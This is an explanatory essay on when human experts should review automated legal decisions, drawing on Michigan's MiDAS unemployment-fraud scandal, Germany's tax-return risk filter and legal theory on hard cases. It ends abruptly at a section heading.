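# Human oversight of automated legal decisions: when experts should review unclear cases, and what can go wrong

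## What expert review of an automated decision involves

Courts, public agencies and companies use software to decide, or to recommend, whether a worker gets unemployment benefit, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, or whether an applicant gets a loan. An automated decision is any decision about a person that software produces, whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. Expert review means that a person with the relevant training and authority (a judge, a caseworker, an arbitrator or, in medicine, a doctor) checks the output or takes over the decision. Governments rely heavily on such review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend it, including statutes, bills and agency guidance.

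*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a claim for unemployment benefit in Colorado to show how much a decision can depend on facts and judgments that a short claim form does not supply. An employer, citing its budget, permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, and the worker quits within a week. The going rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38. For someone who quits over a pay cut, state guidance requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. Nobody recorded whether this worker objected. A caseworker could phone to find out, but software that has to answer yes or no would decide without knowing, and if it refused the claim, the worker would lose their income because nobody had asked.

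### Five reasons why a case is unclear

The Colorado claim is an equivocal case, meaning that the facts, the rule or the system's prediction does not clearly settle the outcome. A case can be equivocal for at least five reasons. Distinguishing them is useful because a reviewer can do a lot about some and nothing about others.

A reviewer can help most when facts are missing, because the reviewer can go and find them. Afane and colleagues define a formal test for such gaps. Let *R* be the set of requirements that the law sets for a decision, and *F* the facts in the claim. The gap *G* is the set of requirements in *R* that *F* does not support. A system should decide only when *G* is empty, and should otherwise name what is missing. If the claim does not record whether a worker objected, that counts as a gap, because the lack of a record is not evidence that the worker kept quiet. This test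 differs from measuring the system's confidence, since a model can assign high confidence to an answer based on the claim as written even when the claim lacks the one fact that would reverse it.

Sometimes no information is missing, but the facts on file contradict each other. An employer may say that a worker resigned, while the worker says she was fired. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, the EU institutions' privacy regulator), gives the example of income records that conflict with the income a welfare claimant declared. A reviewer who only rereads the two statements adds much less than one who asks for a payslip or a letter, interviews both sides and, if that doesn't settle the matter, judges whom to believe.

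A score near the cut-off raises a different problem. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 20 percent. Applicants at 19 and 21 percent are nearly alike, and the line between them reflects the lender's policy more than any difference between them. Casey and Niblett (2025), writing about AI in civil courts in *Problems with Probability*, see no obviously correct way to turn a predicted probability into a yes-or-no legal decision. A reviewer who looks at the same data as the model may have nothing to add in such a case. The reviewer can help only by knowing something the score leaves out, for instance that the applicant missed payments while in hospital.

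Models are also applied to people unlike anyone in their training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can abstain, or withhold a prediction when they are likely to be wrong. It distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is novel. Ambiguous cases commonly lie close to the decision boundary, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), while novel ones fall where there was little or no training data. An ordinary model still returns a prediction for a novel case, and that prediction can be far from the cut-off, so the case may not look uncertain even though the model had almost no relevant data.

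When a case involves an unusual person, a reviewer can add knowledge of how that person differs from most. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example. Software may estimate a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor who knows about the refusal can disregard the estimate. But the reviewer may never have seen such a case either, and would then have only general good sense to rely on.

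The remaining problem is vague rules, which use terms such as "good cause", "reasonable efforts" and "willful misconduct". In the Colorado claim, a reviewer could find out by phone whether the worker objected, but would have to judge whether a cut of $10 an hour was unreasonable. Under the guidance, the adjudicator should consider whether the employer cut one person's pay or everyone's, the state of the economy and of the firm, and whether similar workers accepted. Some of these are facts to collect, but weighing them requires interpreting the rule, and two competent reviewers may interpret it differently. Legal theorists discuss this problem under the name "hard cases".

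As the Colorado claim shows, one case can be unclear for several reasons at once. This limits what a reviewer can do with a bare uncertainty flag, which marks a prediction as uncertain without giving the reason. The reviewer cannot tell from the flag whether to look for a document, interpret a statute, or accept that more thought will not help.

### Three ways to arrange the review

In the most familiar arrangement, the system only advises and a reviewer decides every case, as when a judge reads a risk score before setting bail. Green reports that Canada's federal government requires something similar for automated decisions that are likely to have a high or very high impact, where a human must make the final decision. A reviewer's departure from the system's recommendation is called an override. This arrangement saves little staff time, because someone still has to deal with every case,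 and it exposes the reviewer to the system's recommendation every time.

Under referral, the system decides the cases it classes as clear and passes the rest to a person, so people review fewer cases. The EDPS wants welfare software to do this when records conflict or a claimant's hardship is undocumented. Referral depends on accurate sorting, because no one reviews a wrong decision in a case that the system classes as clear. The EDPS also warns against assuming that the handover will happen. Many systems cannot reliably assess the limits of their own competence, and even one that detects high uncertainty may continue if its designers gave it no way to hand over the case.

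Referral also treats people unequally. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), raises the problem that human input in a process can look adequate overall while some people still get a fully automated decision. For example, an agency could truthfully say that its caseworkers review thousands of claims a month even if no caseworker saw some of the claims it decided.

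In the third arrangement, the system decides every case, and a reviewer acts only after a complaint. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey expressly give people this right to human review. This arrangement costs the agency least, but it puts the burden of seeking review on the person the decision has already hurt. Green points out that many people will lack the means or knowledge to ask, and that a remedy can come slowly even for those who do. Complaints are also a poor sample of errors, because people rarely complain about a benefit they got by mistake, and those least able to cope with a wrong refusal may be the least able to contest it.

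Agencies can combine all three, with referral at the start and a right to complain at the end. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) bases the choice on the risk to people's rights. It says that processing likely to put those rights at high risk needs more formal and robust oversight, while lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight.

### Whose act does the decision need?

The usual phrase for all of this, a "human in the loop", covers two importantly different roles, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define by cause and effect. A person's role is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. It is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective one to a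 switch.

On an older scale of automation, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion only if a human approves it. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and goes ahead if they don't. The official might see almost the same screen at both levels, but if they don't respond, the decision takes effect only at level six.

On Baum and Laux's account, a mandatory signature is constitutive however routine it has become, because there is no decision without it. Having a constitutive role therefore doesn't show that someone oversees decisions well. An official who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. A supervisor with the preparation and power to stop a bad decision may protect people better, even if no decision needs their approval.

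A reviewer who decides every case has a constitutive role, and one who acts on complaints has a corrective role. Under the third arrangement, referral, the reviewer has a constitutive role in the cases that the system passes on, and no role in the others unless someone also monitors those. These classifications depend largely on what one counts as part of "the process", as Baum and Laux acknowledge with the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its route by itself.

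Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor altogether. It comes from robotics, where signals run from sensors to a controller and back out to motors, and an operator can be part of that circuit. A decision about a loan or a benefit has no such return path. "On the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but need not. Wilson and colleagues think that neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" specifies who is involved, what they can see, when they can act, or whether their actions change anything. The complaint is fair, and the constitutive/corrective distinction answers only part of it, because it settles whether the decision needs a person's act but not what the person knows or has time to do.

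### What people hope for from review, and what they fear

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person involved, including unflattering ones such as preserving jobs or being able to show that something has been done. In legal settings, the argument for involving a person rests mostly on four of them.

A reviewer may learn facts the system never had, as when the caseworker phones the Colorado worker. A reviewer can also consider the individual. The UK data protection regulator notes in its draft guidance, ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), that what holds for a large part of the population may not hold for a given member of it. But if reviewers tailor every case, Crootof and colleagues note, the system loses the advantage of treating like cases alike. Green describes the same tension as one that judges, police officers and social workers faced long before they used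 software.

Review can also supply reasons for a decision. Someone who learns why an agency refused their claim can decide whether to accept the refusal, and knows what to dispute if not. A reviewer can, at least in principle, explain a decision when a model cannot. But a reviewer who does not know how the system reached its answer can only make up a justification afterwards.

People also hope that expert review will make somebody answerable for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that holding the reviewer responsible can be fair if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish named a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash, protecting the system and the people who built or bought it.

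Not all reasons for human review depend on accuracy. A lawmaker who thinks a judge should face a defendant before jailing him may want the judge there even if the software makes fewer mistakes. Someone who wants review because it catches errors has to show that it does. Arguments about human review often go wrong because one side cites error rates while the other cites dignity.

The main concern about accuracy is that the reviewer may make decisions worse. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), describes two opposite ways this can happen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. It causes errors of omission, as when a caseworker overlooks a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, as when a caseworker signs a fraud finding although a payslip in the file contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a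 system's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Reviewers can also bring in their own prejudices.

We can learn little about the quality of review from the number of overrides alone. If reviewers change 2 percent of recommendations, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be paying attention. Reviewers who change 40 percent may be correcting errors or introducing them. To tell which, we need to know whether the changed decisions were better, and in law, unlike in much of medicine, the right answer often never becomes known.

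A reviewer may also rubber-stamp an automated decision, formally approving it without really examining it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

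A token human review can leave a person worse off than an openly automated decision would. Under UK data protection law, as the ICO explains it, special safeguards apply to significant decisions that are *solely automated*, meaning that they lack meaningful human involvement (involvement that is more than a formality). Green argues that laws of this type give organisations an incentive to add a token reviewer to avoid the rules. The person affected then gets neither the safeguards nor a real review.

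## Michigan's automatic findings of unemployment fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse people of benefit fraud, find them guilty and collect money from them. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), followed fixed rules that the agency had set. In many cases, a person reviewed the finding only if the claimant appealed. The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70 percent of them.

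The fullest account of how this worked is *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five former claimants. Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment of benefits and an intentional misrepresentation or omission that caused it. Wage records can help show an overpayment, but MiDAS issued thousands of findings of intent without any way to establish what claimants had intended.

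### From a wage record to a fraud finding

A case usually started when a former employer objected to the claim, for instance by alleging that the worker had quit, or when MiDAS compared benefit payments with employers' wage reports and found both in the same quarter. If the employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder gave an example in her partial dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later federal appeal in the same lawsuit. A woman draws benefits in January, then finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS treats her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits look improper. One of the plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

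MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire that did not use the word "fraud". The first question asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, but the software ignored a "no". The second question asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, none of which was that they had qualified for them. As Batchelder describes the rules, four of the answers, such as having reported net pay instead of gross, led to a demand for repayment but no finding of fraud. "I needed the money" and two answers to the effect that someone else had filed or certified the claim led straight to a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

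The rules also treated claimants as having deliberately lied or concealed something if they did not answer a questionnaire within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-misrepresentation cases it reviewed resulted from an unreturned questionnaire. But people had other reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched back six years, so many of them had stopped drawing benefits long before. It sent the form to online accounts they no longer used or to old postal addresses, and the agency did not follow up when letters came back. A system that treated a missing reply as a missing fact, as the Colorado researchers propose, would have stopped at this point instead of finding fraud.

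After a fraud finding, the claimant had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times their value if they came to $500 or more, and usually double if they came to less. Interest ran at 1 percent a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. According to testimony that Batchelder cites, no other state had so high a penalty, and most charged 10 to 15 percent. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment. The agency could then intercept tax refunds and garnish wages, taking part of a person's pay through the employer. It collected $5,983.71 from another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, in these ways.

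### What the state's own review found

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and began reviewing old ones in 2016. In February 2017, to settle the federal lawsuit *Zynda v. Arwood*, it agreed to re-examine the automatic findings and chose to extend the review to all fraud findings from the period.

The 93 percent error rate that most news reports used comes from the first stage of the review. Associated Press (2017) reported that this stage covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. Batchelder's dissent attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases in 2016 as the agency's own work. The agency's parent department, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency,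 gives the final figures in its statement *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Stage of the review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, decided by computer (final) | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, referred to an investigator (final) | 22,589 | 44% |

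The two final groups add up to 62,784 cases. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, which covers the same results, lists 43,928 total reversals.

Published totals of those affected differ partly because some count people and others count cases, and one person could have several cases. The district court reported 67,740 individuals, based on a state spreadsheet. That is probably a count of cases, since the agency reviewed 62,784 cases and appeals had already resolved another 4,955, for a total of 67,739. The Talent Investment Agency reported 49,910 people.

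The number of findings that involved no person is less certain. According to the August figures, the computer alone resolved 64 percent of the reviewed cases. Yet the court also records an agency estimate that only about 14.8 percent of the findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication", a term the parties used inconsistently. The number of cases classed as having staff involvement also fell, from roughly 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August. The rates of 85 and 44 percent are the best available, but the line between the two groups depends on how much staff had to do for a case to count as involving them.

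The gap between the two rates also does not measure how much good the staff did, because cases were not assigned at random and investigators may have received the ones with stronger evidence. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not always mean the claimant owed nothing. Examiners also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whatever the claimant had done. The 85 percent is therefore the share of findings that the agency could not support, and some of those claimants may have lied. But without proof of intent, there was no legal basis for the penalty, which made up most of the debt.

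### Why cases with staff involvement also went wrong

Staff could open a case, enter a paper reply, or record that none had come. They could also make the fraud finding, but they used the same decision rules as the software, so they would make the same mistakes on the same file. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a companion ruling, Judge David Lawson concluded that these rules required a finding of fraud against anyone who had not replied, whether staff or the software applied them.

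The case of Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, had more human involvement than most. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the steps in her file, and an examiner swore that he had made the decision and his manager had approved it. The agency had mailed her questionnaire to an address in Flint where she probably no longer lived. In November 2014 a notice sent to the same address came back as undeliverable. In late December she phoned to unlock her online account and gave a homeless shelter as her new address. An employee who noticed the returned letter could have asked for her side of the story, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and less than three weeks after her call the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

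In other files it is unclear whether a person decided anything. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires in 2012 and ignored two more that he thought were duplicates. In December 2014 an employee entered his old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases. The stages that closed those cases about four hours later are marked "batch" in the log, which indicates an automatic step. An employee nevertheless swore that she had decided his claims, and gave his failure to respond as a reason.

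The Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim review shows what staff could have found out. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that had some staff involvement. In 72 percent of those, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. A weekly breakdown from the employer would have settled many of these cases, although the agency complained that employers often failed to supply one. Without a breakdown, the agency should have concluded that it could not prove its case. In another 15 percent, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 percent, the agency already had the information on file, but it had arrived after the decision.

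Staff had also worked under pressure to find fraud more often. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised on the project and later managed it, urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. That hesitation was one of the few safeguards in the old process. CSG proposed that MiDAS suggest decisions for an examiner to review, rather than make them automatically. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing with the software would have been less work than overriding it.

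Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The ban would have prevented many of the worst cases, but people worked on Davison's file at nearly every step. Someone needed to contact her and consider whether she had meant to deceive anyone.

### How few people appealed

Everyone accused could appeal to an administrative law judge, and there were several further levels of review. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7 percent. The agency later reversed almost 70 percent of the findings that nobody appealed. Far fewer of those findings would have been wrong if wrongly accused people had generally been able to object. The later review corrected so many because claimants did not have to request it.

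Many claimants learned of the finding only when the agency took their tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had passed. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Claimants who did receive the notices got two documents with the same title but different contents, and neither referred to the other. The fraud notice gave no reason for thinking that the claimant had lied. According to Batchelder, state auditors found that over 90 percent of calls to the phone number on the notices went unanswered. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015. Batchelder writes that claimants had no record of the agency's reasons to help them prepare for the hearing.

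Some claimants had a chance to see the accusation. One of them, Cahoo, admitted deleting the agency's emails, and someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. But she had stopped drawing benefits in 2013, and the emails did not mention fraud.

Protesting on time did not always stop the agency from taking money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency billed Grant Bauserman for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested within the deadline, and the hearings office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before it had dealt with his protest. In September the agency read what he had submitted, accepted that he had been eligible all along, and declared its findings void. It then returned the money.

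### Bauserman's claim against the state

Bauserman sued the agency that same month on behalf of everyone in his position, arguing that it had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The agency first argued that the claims came too late. An appeals court agreed in 2017, counting the six-month limit from the date of the fraud notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the limit ran from the seizure of the property, so the claims of Bauserman and a second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, were on time. A third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had still missed the deadline and lost his claim.

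The agency also argued that the constitution gave people no right to sue the state for damages, and that appeals under unemployment law were an adequate remedy. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected this by four votes to three. It held that people can claim damages for a breach of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The court found that a benefits appeal was not adequate because the plaintiffs wanted compensation for how the agency had taken their money. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create such a right to damages.

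The ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decided only that they could sue. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). To be paid, people had to submit a registration form and then a claim form by deadlines in April 2023, though some had lost money partly because they missed an earlier form. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people joined. Many of the 49,910 had no claim, because the settlement covered wrongful collection and the agency had never collected anything from them.

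### Cahoo's claims against officials and contractors

Cahoo and the other federal plaintiffs sued agency employees and private contractors in 2017. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG argued that automation had not injured the plaintiffs because human examiners had decided at least four of the five cases. They also argued that the agency alone controlled the rules. Lawson let the claims proceed. He reasoned that the rules had produced the findings with or without an examiner, that FAST had configured almost all of the system, and that CSG had managed the project as well as giving advice.

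Human involvement did help the defendants avoid a class action. Lawson saw strong evidence that MiDAS failed basic requirements of due process, but he refused to let the five plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left them with their individual claims. He refused partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case and because a court would have to determine whether each person had actually received notice.

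The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* shows that officials had received warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules but that nobody had acted on his advice. In September 2015 a Labor Department official told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. Lawson dismissed three other employees from the case but kept Geskey and Moffett-Massey in it.

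Both then claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The Sixth Circuit had refused it in 2019, when the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits without a prior hearing. By 2023 the evidence showed that the remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits and that the agency had seized their property months or years after the finding. The Sixth Circuit granted immunity by two votes to one, while the claims against FAST and CSG remained pending. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton agreed that it made no sense to let a program make findings that depend on intent. But he reasoned that the agency had sent notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took anything, and that no earlier case clearly established that this was too little. In Batchelder's view, the harm was complete once the agency issued the finding,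 so a right to appeal afterwards could not make up for the lack of a fair hearing beforehand.

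## Dividing easy cases from hard ones in courts, tax offices and visa offices

Michigan let software decide whether people had lied, which depends on evidence about each person. A more cautious approach leaves such questions to people and automates only what the rules already settle. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, sets out an influential version of this approach in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019). He predicts that purely human systems will give way to hybrid ones, in which software handles routine cases and people handle hard ones, much as an autopilot flies most of a journey and leaves emergencies to the pilot.

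Wu's main example is the control of hate speech on Facebook and Twitter. Software took over more and more of this work, but hard questions kept arising, and Facebook planned a review board to rule on the most difficult ones. Wu wants courts to divide their work in a similar way. Automating routine cases and filings would leave judges more time for the hard cases, and for deciding which cases are hard. Wu thinks courts that bring software into bail and sentencing, where a decision can change someone's life, have it "exactly backward".

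When Wu wrote, AI had mostly succeeded at following rules and matching patterns. Language models can now draft legal reasoning, so the argument for giving hard cases to people depends less on what software can do and more on who should decide them. Wu also addressed who should decide, suggesting that people may accept the same decision more readily from a court than from a program.

### What makes a case hard

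Wu calls a case easy if settled rules cover it, and hard if the boundaries of a rule are unclear, if rules contradict each other, or if enforcing them would affect other principles. The distinction owes much to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that every general rule has a settled core and an uncertain margin, because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation. Existing law does not settle cases in the margin, so judges have to choose an answer and to that extent make new law.

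Ronald Dworkin's essay "Hard Cases" (1975) rejected the view that judges may decide either way in cases that the rules do not settle, although a footnote in Wu's essay cites it for that view. Dworkin thought judges in such cases must still apply legal principles and look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. He often used the New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In Dworkin's view, the grandson had never had a right to the money, so the judges did not invent this answer.

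Hart and Dworkin give different reasons for wanting a person to decide hard cases. On Hart's view, a hard case has no answer until someone with the authority to choose decides it, so better software cannot find one. Dworkin thinks an answer already exists, in which case a system that was good enough at moral and legal argument might find it. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, thinks neither view supports enthusiasts for algorithmic judges, because they treat law as certain and determinate. That conflicts with the standard account of how appeal judges decide hard cases and with its established rivals.

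*Riggs* also shows why hard cases are difficult to identify in advance. The will was valid, it named the grandson, and the statute was clear. Software that sorted cases by whether a rule covered them would have classed the case as easy and let the murderer inherit. The legal theorist Lon Fuller made a related point against Hart in 1958. In his example, veterans want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, but deciding whether the park's ban on vehicles applies requires asking what the ban is for.

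### One tax return in the German filter

Germany has divided income tax cases this way since January 2017. The 2016 bill, published by the Bundestag (the federal parliament), warned that without reform, tax offices might become unable to do their work as the constitution requires. Under section 155(4) of *The Fiscal Code of Germany*, tax offices may now assess tax fully automatically if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it.

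A risk filter sorts the tax returns. The Code requires officials to examine the returns that the filter selects and allows them to choose others themselves. The system must also select enough returns at random for a thorough check, and the authorities must regularly test whether it works. They may not publish its details if doing so could endanger lawful and consistent taxation. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, nevertheless describes some of the triggers, including items that a taxpayer declares for the first time and figures that differ sharply from the previous year's.

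Suppose a hospital technician in Mainz files her tax return. Her employer has already sent her wage data to the tax office, and the law treats those figures as her own statement unless she contradicts them. She claims the cost of a 15-kilometre commute, as she did last year. The filter finds nothing to check, and the system issues her tax notice without an official reading the return.

If she claims 60 kilometres instead, the change from last year may trigger a note asking an official to check the distance. Rent from a flat she has let for the first time could trigger another. The tax administration generally expects officials to deal only with these notes, so the official who gets the file may check only the commute and the rent.

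She can also bring in an official herself. The return must include a field for anything she thinks a person should consider, and any entry there takes the case out of automatic processing. For example, she might explain why a course whose cost she deducted was necessary for her job. Even if she leaves the field blank, the random draw may pick her return, and an official should then examine all of it.

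Most returns still go to an official. In *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026), another state's finance ministry reports that software handled 18 percent of income tax cases there from start to finish in 2025.

### Finland and Canada draw the line elsewhere

While the German filter sorts individual returns, Finland's general rule, which took effect in May 2023, starts with types of matter. Under section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed beforehand that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed any parts that need it. For instance, an official could judge whether illness excuses a late application, and software could then calculate the benefit.

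The software must follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law, which excludes a model that learns its own rules from past decisions. The person concerned must be able to request a correction free of charge, unless the decision gives them what they asked for. MiDAS would have failed the first step of the Finnish test, because whether someone meant to deceive an agency always requires individual consideration.

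Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used software to sort some visitor visa applications, with rules derived partly from officers' past decisions. If the software classes an application as straightforward, it can approve the applicant's eligibility, which includes whether they are likely to leave when the visa expires. An officer still checks for a criminal record or a security risk before issuing the visa. All other applications go to an officer for a full decision. The department says the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

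### Who decides that a case is easy

Calling a case easy is a legal judgment, because it assumes that the known facts are the ones that matter and that no principle prevents the rule from applying. The person affected may never learn that anyone made this judgment. In Germany, joint federal and state working groups adjust the tax filter's risk rules in confidence. The secrecy makes sense because taxpayers who knew the thresholds could keep false claims just below them, but it also prevents honest taxpayers from disputing how the filter classed their returns.

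The judgment is harder to inspect when a model makes it. In May 2025 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia added a machine-learning tool to the filter in four tax offices. According to *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus* (2026), in the tax advisers' journal Gestaltende Steuerberatung, the tool looks for patterns that indicate a return needs no check. Four more offices joined in October, and the state is also developing the tool for the rest of Germany. Baden-Württemberg said in January 2026 that it used no AI in its filter. heise online's *Tax Office 2.0* reports that a draft of the Annual Tax Act 2026 would let tax authorities train AI on real taxpayers' data.

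Past decisions can be a misleading guide to which cases are easy, because a decision can be predictable even when the law does not settle it. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After the researchers excluded decisions that no simple rule could explain, a short set of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and criminal record reproduced at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for most of the magistrates. But the rules varied from one magistrate to another. A magistrate treated similar cases alike 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 percent of the time. A model trained on one magistrate's decisions could therefore classify a case as easy even though another magistrate would have decided it the other way.

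The decisions that Manchanda and colleagues set aside made up between 2 and 33 percent of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them and found that every one involved a data error, charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or details that came up at the hearing but were never entered as data. The dataset gave no sign that these cases were unusual, so a filter using it would have missed what the magistrates learned at the hearings.

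One reply to this objection is that every legal system sorts its cases somehow. In Harris County, staff already screen defendants before any hearing, and magistrates release some of them on the papers alone. It matters more whether someone who knows why a case is unusual can correct the sorting. The German free-text field lets taxpayers do this before the decision by writing a few sentences, without having to appeal, but it only helps those who realise that their case is unusual. The technician who does not know that a deduction is doubtful has no reason to write anything. When members of Baden-Württemberg's parliament asked whether taxpayers could have a person intervene, the ministry replied only that it upheld their rights, such as access to their data and the right to object.

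### Mistakes among the cleared cases

Nobody reviews a return that the filter wrongly clears, and some mistakes make a return look safer. If the technician overstated her commute last year and nobody noticed, the same figure this year matches her record, so a check for sudden changes won't flag it.

Random checks are the main remedy, but a small sample catches few of the errors and can miss rare faults entirely. Suppose an agency clears 100,000 applications by software and 1 percent of those decisions are wrong. A random 2 percent sample contains 2,000 files and about 20 of the 1,000 errors. If the reviewers catch all 20, the agency learns its true error rate, but the other 980 people are no better off unless the agency then looks for similar cases. If the reviewers miss half, the agency will believe that its error rate is 0.5 percent. If a fault affects only ten of the 100,000 people, the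 sample has about an 82 percent chance of including none of them.

The German experience suggests that the quality of checks deserves as much attention as the sample size. From the 2018 tax year, Rhineland-Palatinate cut the share of returns it selects at random from 3 percent to 2 percent, the rate in the other states. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined 488 assessments from the random selection and found defects in 293 (60 percent). The defects included legal errors and doubtful claims that officials had not properly investigated, so the 293 tax bills were not necessarily all wrong. The offices had undercharged by about €184,000 and overcharged by about €9,000.

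Officials were supposed to examine these returns in full, but the auditors saw no difference in breadth or depth between these checks and those on returns where officials only had to deal with the filter's notes. Officials made further inquiries in only one case in five and often skipped simple checks, such as the distance to work, even when a claim looked doubtful. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems. The state tax office replied that most of the cases predated its staff training and that officials were now changing more of the randomly selected returns.

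The poor checks also affected returns that no official saw, because the groups that adjust the filter nationally rely mostly on results from the random selection. If an official approves a wrong return without looking into it, it will look like one the filter could safely have cleared. The auditors wanted officials to request supporting documents, ignore informal minimum amounts, and not accept a claim just because it seemed plausible. They also wanted a second person to sign off on the random cases. These measures take up staff time that automation was supposed to save.

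### When the law stops developing

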